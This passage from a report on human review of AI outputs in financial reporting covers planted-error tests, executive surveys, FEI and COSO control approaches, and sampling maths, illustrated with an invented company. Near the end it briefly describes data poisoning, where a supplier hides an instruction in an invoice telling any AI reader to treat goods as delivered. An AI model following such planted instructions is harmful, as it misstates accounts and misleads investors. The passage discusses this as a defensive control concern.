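Wiles and colleagues gave every participant the same 20 minutes and didn't ask anyone to write down an expected answer first, so their experiment doesn't measure how much a lighter workload or writing down an expected answer would help. Both probably do help, for the reasons discussed with Calder's leases and credit losses.

#### Planted errors

A company can measure its own reviewers by planting errors in copies of AI outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. Knowing that some items are wrong also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a design that Calder could adapt. The researchers put 36 errors into an AI-written research paper and gave every reviewer the same version, so differences between groups couldn't come from one group having an easier paper. Reviewers had a one-hour limit, and one group could search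 the underlying code but couldn't use AI tools.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If Calder plants 20 errors and a reviewer finds 14, the measured rate is 70%, but the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. *Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted errors can overstate detection. People tend to plant errors they can easily imagine, such as a rent with an extra zero, and those are the easiest to find. It is better to plant copies of mistakes the tool has actually made. Someone also has to make sure no planted errors get into the ledger.

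### What executives report about AI errors

The most widely quoted figure on AI errors in corporate reporting comes from Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (August 2026), in which 26% of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. The survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives, in North America, Latin America, Europe and the Asia Pacific region. Workiva sells software for controlling and tracing reported data, so it benefits if readers worry about errors.

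Accounts of a Workiva survey disagree about whether AI errors were caught internally. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* describes errors that "had reached investors, external audiences, or company boards". Workiva's own release also says that the errors reached these audiences, and Associations Now's *Reports* (2026) quotes the survey report to the same effect. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, reports that internal audits detected the mistakes first, which would mean that the controls had worked. Lagonsin's version is probably a mistake, because it contradicts both Workiva's release and the quoted survey report.

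Even as Workiva words it, the 26% figure is not the share of companies that published wrong accounts. Board members are insiders for this purpose, yet the figure counts a wrong percentage on a board slide the same as a misstatement in an annual report. "External audiences" could include readers of a sustainability report or a press release. The figure also doesn't measure how large the errors were or how many correct outputs the same companies produced.

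The survey also found that 84% of executives were confident in the accuracy of AI outputs in an annual report without human review. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (2026) breaks that down into 45% very confident and 39% somewhat confident, and calls it likely false confidence. This confidence doesn't strictly conflict with finding errors, since a company can find one serious error among thousands of good outputs. Practitioners, who are closer to the work, were less confident, at 76% according to FM magazine.

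CFOs can be confident in AI and still want its output reviewed. In the Datarails survey of 270 CFOs, only 5% said they would give the board an AI-produced financial report without human review, ITPro reports. The survey also found that finance teams spend 26% of their working week checking AI output, or about ten hours of a 40-hour week. That figure measures time spent on review, not how many errors reviewers catch.

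In BDO's survey of 200 finance leaders, which O'Bannon covered on 5 November 2026, 95% said they were very or somewhat prepared to explain AI-generated estimates and other financial information to their external auditor and provide supporting evidence. But only 49% had the documentation and processes to substantiate all their AI-assisted outputs. Part of the gap comes from the words "somewhat" and "all", because a company with good records for nine out of ten estimates could truthfully say that it was somewhat prepared and that it could not substantiate every output. The survey also found that 86% were concerned that over-reliance on AI could reduce human judgment. These figures don't measure how many estimates were wrong.

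An even higher figure comes from a survey by Macabacus, which sells software for building and checking financial models, of its own users. The headline of its 2026 press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client*, is narrower than the survey question. In the German version, Macabacus says that 62% believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past 12 months. Respondents mostly prepare deal models and client presentations, so the survey doesn't cover published accounts.

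| Evidence | Type | What it found | Main limit for external reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Measured catch rate | Managers with the AI tool found 41% of planted errors | Budgets and job descriptions, with 20 minutes for five |
| Choi and Xie | Field data and a pilot experiment | Experienced accountants intervened more when AI confidence was low | Mostly bookkeeping at smaller companies |
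| Huang and colleagues | Measured AI performance | The best model passed 69% of audit tasks on one attempt | Invented companies and no human review |
| Benchek and colleagues | Measured AI performance | The leading model met 56.4% of criteria on accounting tasks | No human review |
| Workiva | Self-report | 26% of executives said AI errors had reached external audiences or board members | No error rate, and boards count as an audience |
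| BDO | Self-report | 95% felt at least somewhat prepared to explain AI-generated information to auditors | Doesn't measure accuracy |

Researchers could calculate a real error rate by asking companies in a survey how many AI outputs they had checked against the sources and how many of those were wrong, but few executives could answer from memory. A company that keeps the review records described earlier could calculate its own rate, though this would leave out any errors its reviewers missed.

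### Errors that become public

Restatements and enforcement cases are a poor guide to how often AI errors get into published accounts. A company that restates its accounts has to explain what was wrong with them, but it doesn't have to say whether a language model or an accountant misread a contract. It may describe the cause only as "insufficient review of complex agreements". If the error was immaterial, the company can often correct it in a later period without reissuing the old accounts.

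Errors can also take years to surface. SEC investigations often take two years or more, and many companies have only recently begun using AI to close their books. An impairment forecast from 2026 may not look wrong until 2029, and by then people could reasonably blame the economy. A short list of public cases could therefore mean that there are very few errors, or that there are many that nobody has found or traced to AI.

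AI errors are easier to find when outsiders can check the source. In a 2025 case outside financial reporting, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained references to works that don't exist. Anyone with a library catalogue could check those references, and a university researcher did. Calder's investors can't check its leases because they have never seen them. If Calder's reviewers and its auditor both miss a misread rent, outsiders may be unable to find it.

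## When checking every output can be reduced

A company can reasonably stop checking every output of an AI tool once it has measured how often the tool is wrong, knows how much money the errors could total, and has a way to notice if the tool gets worse. This works for repetitive items that someone can compare with a document, but much less well for estimates. 观点新媒体 reported that the SEC's chief accountant accepts fewer item-by-item checks once a system has proved reliable, but still expects human oversight.

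### Why companies want to check less

Calder Equipment, the invented company, receives 10,000 supplier invoices a year, and an AI tool assigns each one to an account and period. At three minutes an invoice, checking them all takes a person 500 hours a year. If Calder also used AI agents for its expense claims and bank receipts, it could easily have 200,000 items a year to check. That would take 10,000 hours, or about five full-time jobs.

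Companies also use AI to check items that people never had time to check. According to KPMG, Alphabet's controller Amie Thuener described AI agents at a December 2025 conference that audit every employee expense report, where people had previously checked small samples. Alphabet would lose most of that benefit if a person had to confirm every result.

Reviewers don't reliably catch more errors by reading more. A reviewer who gets 40 well-chosen invoices may be more effective than one who gets 800. The managers who found only 41% of planted errors had five documents each, and COSO lists "alert fatigue" among the reasons people miss real incidents.

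### The four approaches in FEI's framework

In June 2026 FEI, the association of finance leaders, published its framework on AI and ICFR. A committee of controllers and chief accounting officers from large listed companies wrote it, with help from academics. The committee members know the work well, but their companies would save money from lighter review. Auditors don't have to accept the framework.

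FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* explains that people may not be able to inspect the logic behind an AI output, so the framework focuses on testing outcomes. For Calder, that means opening the invoice to see what the supplier did.

The framework covers both AI that does accounting work and AI that a company relies on as a control. The second use needs more caution, because if the AI misses a wrong entry, there may be no later check to catch it. For either use, FEI offers four approaches that a company can combine.

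#### Human in the loop

FEI's version of this approach needn't mean checking every output. At Calder, people could check invoices above $500,000 and the first invoice from any new supplier. People are good at noticing what the documents leave out. For example, a factory manager might know that a "repair" was really a new engine that will last ten years, so Calder should record it as an asset. This approach fails if reviewers get too many items or see only what the AI selected.

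#### Performance testing

In performance testing, the company runs the tool on items for which it already knows the right answers. Calder might choose 500 old invoices, have two accountants code each one separately without seeing the tool's answer, and ask a third to settle any disagreements. Some existing ledger entries may be wrong, so using them as the answer key, though quicker, could count the tool's repetition of old mistakes as correct.

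COSO also suggests stress-testing edge cases, which for Calder would include credit notes and invoices that span the year-end. Each type of item needs its own score, because a tool that codes 490 ordinary invoices correctly and all 10 equipment purchases incorrectly still scores 98% overall.

Performance testing is especially useful for comparing two versions of a tool, because Calder can run the same invoices through both. Calder should run them several times, since the answers may vary. The test becomes misleading when the invoices no longer resemble current work, or when staff keep adjusting the prompt until the tool passes. To guard against the second problem, Calder can set aside 100 test invoices that the people who configure the tool never see.

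#### Multi-model validation

A second, independent "challenger" model can do the same work, and a person reviews the cases where the two disagree. This catches random errors and misreadings specific to one model. A sudden increase in disagreements can also reveal that a vendor has changed one of the models.

Suppose Calder's tool and the challenger each get 200 of the 10,000 invoices wrong (2%). If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about four invoices (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02). A person who resolved the disagreements correctly would fix nearly all of the tool's errors.

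Suppose Calder's tool and the challenger make the same mistake on 50 invoices and disagree on 300 others, half of them because the challenger is wrong and Calder's tool is right. Even if a person resolves all 300 disagreements correctly, the 50 shared errors stay in the ledger because nobody has a reason to check them.

Two models can make the same error because they were trained on similar text, read the same bad scan, or weren't given an email that changes the answer. Two products with different names may also run on the same underlying model. Calder can estimate how often two models share errors by running both on its test invoices and counting the identical wrong answers.

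The second opinion can also come from rule-based software. A rule that compares each invoice with its purchase order will make mistakes too, but it is less likely than a second language model to make the same mistakes as the first.

#### Data analytics

The fourth approach is to monitor patterns across all outputs. Calder could compare monthly repair costs with the hours its machines ran and track how often staff reverse the tool's entries. COSO also recommends watching for shifts in confidence scores. If an update makes the tool treat every equipment purchase as a repair, repair costs will jump and someone will probably notice within weeks.

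An error present since the first month is harder to spot because it is part of the normal pattern. Drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as the underlying data change, is also harder to spot, and FEI warns that it may not trigger an obvious alert. Calder should therefore compare each month with both the previous month and a fixed period in which people checked everything.

Monitoring software can also fail. In one of COSO's examples, a system that looked for duplicate supplier records missed matches when new suppliers had been added in a local currency format. An empty list of alerts may mean no problems exist or the software is broken. Calder can check whether the software works by putting a known duplicate in a test copy of the data each month.

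COSO and Thuener add a fifth approach, validation by an independent third party. It can help when a vendor won't let customers test a model thoroughly, but the validator's conclusion covers only the model version and data it tested, and that data may be very different from Calder's invoices.

### What to do with outliers

FEI's framework includes a process for managing and resolving outliers, which are outputs that fall outside the expected pattern but may still be correct. In another COSO example, a wrong currency setting caused a reconciliation tool to flag many matches between group companies as exceptions, and the close took two extra days. The company then set up automatic validation of its currency rates every morning.

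At Calder, each outlier should go to a person with the invoice, the purchase order and the reason for the flag. That person decides from the documents and does not rerun the tool until it gives a more acceptable answer. If the tool was wrong, Calder should search for other invoices with the same feature, including those already in the ledger, because a $3,000 error in one German supplier's invoice could be the only visible sign of a problem with every German invoice.

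Calder also needs to count these errors in the tool's error rate, including any that seem like one-offs. If it leaves them out, the measured rate will be too low.

When the queue grows, people are also tempted to loosen the limits so that fewer items appear, which COSO calls "threshold creep". COSO recommends expiry dates for rules that suppress alerts, so that a shortcut taken during a busy close doesn't become permanent.

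### What 300 correct items prove

Suppose Calder checks a random 300 of its 10,000 invoices against the documents and finds no errors. The tool may still make rare errors that the sample missed. If it got 1% of invoices wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about 5% (0.99^300). The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, so the 10,000 invoices could still contain about 100 errors. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same upper bound.

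| Random items checked | Errors found | 95% upper bound on error rate | Possible errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | About 490 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | About 160 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | About 30 |

The upper bound is roughly the highest error rate compatible with the sample. It isn't a best guess, and the real number of errors could be zero.

Calder's 10,000 invoices total $200 million, so the average is $20,000. If 100 average invoices were posted entirely to the wrong account, and all the errors moved profit in the same direction, the misstatement would be $2 million, well below Calder's $5 million materiality threshold.

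But few of the invoices are close to the average amount. Twenty are for $2 million each, and the rest are below $500,000. A random sample of 300 has about a 54% chance of including none of the large ones. If the tool gets three of the large ones wrong, the $6 million misstatement is material, but there is a 91% chance that Calder's sample contains none of the three.

Calder can fix this by having a person check all 20 large invoices, which takes an hour. The other 9,980 total $160 million, or about $16,000 each. If the upper bound on their error rate is 1%, they could still contain $1.6 million of errors. Calder wants to keep this below $1 million to leave room for errors elsewhere in the accounts, so it checks 500 of them instead of 300. If it finds no errors, the upper bound falls to 0.6%, which means at most about 60 errors, or $960,000.

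All of this holds only if the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If the reviewer caught only 41%, a sample of 300 with no reported errors would be compatible with an error rate of about 2.4% (1% ÷ 0.41), or 240 errors. Coding an invoice is easier than reviewing a budget, so the real catch rate should be higher, but it makes sense to have two people check the sample separately.

If the vendor changes the model in November, Calder also has to start counting again from zero.

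### Four stages from full review to exceptions

Calder can reduce its checking in stages. No regulator has set the numbers in this table, and a company with larger or more unusual invoices would need different ones.

| Stage | What people check | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full review | Every invoice, before it posts | Three months of complete records, including a quarter-end, and a passed performance test |
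| 2. Measured error rate | Every invoice, plus an independent check of 500 random ones | Possible errors below $1 million, with no type of invoice that the tool often gets wrong |
| 3. Risk-based sampling | Every invoice that is large, unusual or from a new supplier, plus 50 random others a month | Six months without a serious miss, and monitoring that has caught planted errors |
| 4. Exception review with monitoring | Exceptions, all large invoices and 25 random others a month | None, because this stage lasts as long as Calder uses the tool |

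In the second stage, the people who check the 500 invoices work from the documents without seeing the tool's answers. The ordinary reviewer sees those answers and may accept a plausible wrong one, so that reviewer's corrections are a poor measure of the error rate.

The third stage saves time only if errors are concentrated in the invoices that people still check. If the randomly selected invoices have errors as often as the unusual ones, Calder doesn't understand where the tool fails and should go back to the second stage.

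In the last stage, sampling and monitoring make up for each other's weaknesses. If the tool's error rate rises to 5%, a month's sample of 25 has about a 72% chance of including at least one error. At 1%, the chance is only 22%. Sampling alone is therefore slow to reveal a problem, but it can eventually find steady errors that monitoring misses because they look normal.

Reducing review saves time, though less than it first appears. Full review takes about 42 hours a month. In the final stage, reviewers spend a little over an hour on the random sample and another 10 hours on 40 exceptions, at 15 minutes each.

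Calder should also agree with its auditor on what evidence it will keep. COSO's definition of reliance excludes cases where a person re-performs a sample of the AI's matches, but it doesn't set a minimum sample size. Checking 25 invoices gives little evidence about the other 800 or so that month. Calder would be wiser to treat the final stage as reliance on the AI and keep the fuller set of evidence.

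### What returns the process to full review

COSO advises companies to set explicit triggers for retraining a model, reconfiguring it or returning to an earlier version. Companies should also put triggers for more human review in writing before anything goes wrong, because staff in the last week of a close will usually have a reason to delay the extra review until the next month.

| Trigger | What goes back to full review | When full review can end |
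|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model, or Calder changes the prompt | Every invoice | After a new performance test and a new random sample |
| A new type of transaction, such as invoices from an acquired business | Invoices of that type | After that type has passed its own test and sample |
| A serious error that the checks missed | Every invoice that could share the cause, or all of them if nobody knows the cause | After a fix and a retest |
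| An unexplained jump in exceptions, reversals or low confidence scores | The accounts affected | When someone has found the cause and dealt with it |

In COSO's example of a tool that monitors expenses, the company retrains the tool if too many of its flags are false alarms or it misses too many bad claims. Before the new version goes live, people test it alongside the old one, and both the control owner and the reviewers sign off.

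Calder should resume checking every output after a $2 million error, or after a small one that nobody can explain, but not after every missed error. Even a tool with an acceptable error rate will make some mistakes, and if a $200 error brought back 42 hours of checking a month, staff would soon stop reporting small errors. COSO expects companies to rely increasingly on tolerance ranges for several measures instead of a single pass or fail.

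These triggers are useful only if Calder can act on them. If it has moved its invoice reviewers to other jobs, there may be nobody to check the outputs when the vendor updates the model on 20 December. It can keep a few trained people who still code some invoices by hand each month, or arrange with the vendor to stay on the old version until the accounts are finished. If it can do neither, it should be able to switch the tool off.

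### Estimates have no answer key

An accountant can find the right answer for a new engine's invoice the same day, but not for Calder's goodwill forecast. Calder also makes only one such forecast a year, so collecting a sample of 300 would take 300 years.

Comparing old forecasts with actual results helps assess an AI's forecasting, but one result is weak evidence about a forecast. If the AI predicts 3% growth and the division grows by 1% because a customer's factory burns down, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Tests on past years can also mislead because a language model's training data may include news from those years. If the data include news from 2024, the model's forecast for 2024 may be partly based on what actually happened.

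Calder has many more results for its credit loss allowance, but they aren't all independent tests, because one recession can affect nearly all of its thousands of customers at once.

A second model is less useful here too. If both models predict 3% growth after reading the same optimistic industry report, their agreement is very little evidence that the figure is right. Disagreement is more informative because it shows the reviewer which assumptions to question.

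Calder can still reduce its checking of some inputs to an estimate. The ages of unpaid invoices and the sales figures in a forecast have source documents, so the staged procedure works for them. A person should still fully review every choice of growth rate or loss rate and reach an independent conclusion.

### Automated controls or human approval

KPMG's conference report says heavy reliance on humans in the loop will probably give way gradually to "more automated and AI-centric controls" as confidence in AI grows. Aaron Anderson, a contributor to FEI's framework, similarly sees a path to more automation as AI systems prove reliable. COSO says AI can help govern AI by cross-checking outputs on a scale that would otherwise be impractical.

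Human approval can be less safe than it seems. An automated comparison checks all 10,000 invoices against the same limits, while a tired reviewer at midnight on the last day of the close may skip some invoices or apply the limits inconsistently.

One reason to keep people involved is that different automated checks can make the same errors. Anita Doutt of the SEC's accounting staff told the same conference that human judgment is still essential as new risks emerge, including data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading material in the data that an AI system uses. For example, a dishonest supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice for any AI reading it to treat the goods as delivered. Two models could both follow the instruction, but a person who phoned the warehouse would find out that nothing had arrived.

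Doutt also said that AI models need continuous monitoring instead of periodic checks. No team could continuously monitor 200,000 items by hand, so Doutt's remarks support more automation as well as continued human judgment.

Accountability doesn't require 10,000 separate approvals either, because the named owner of the total could defend it better with a measured error rate and a list of resolved exceptions.

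The shift KPMG expects is therefore reasonable for repetitive items with a source document, provided each company first measures its own tool's error rate. The argument for automation is much weaker for estimates because there is so little to measure. In both cases, people should approve changes to the tool, the limits for exceptions and any move to lighter review. An AI system can supply the error rates for these decisions, but a person should check the sample they are based on.

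A company that is unsure whether it can reduce checking can test both approaches on the same data. Calder could plant the same 40 errors in two copies of a month's invoices, then have one team review every entry and another review only exceptions and a random sample. It could then compare the number and dollar value of the errors each team missed, and how many hours each took.
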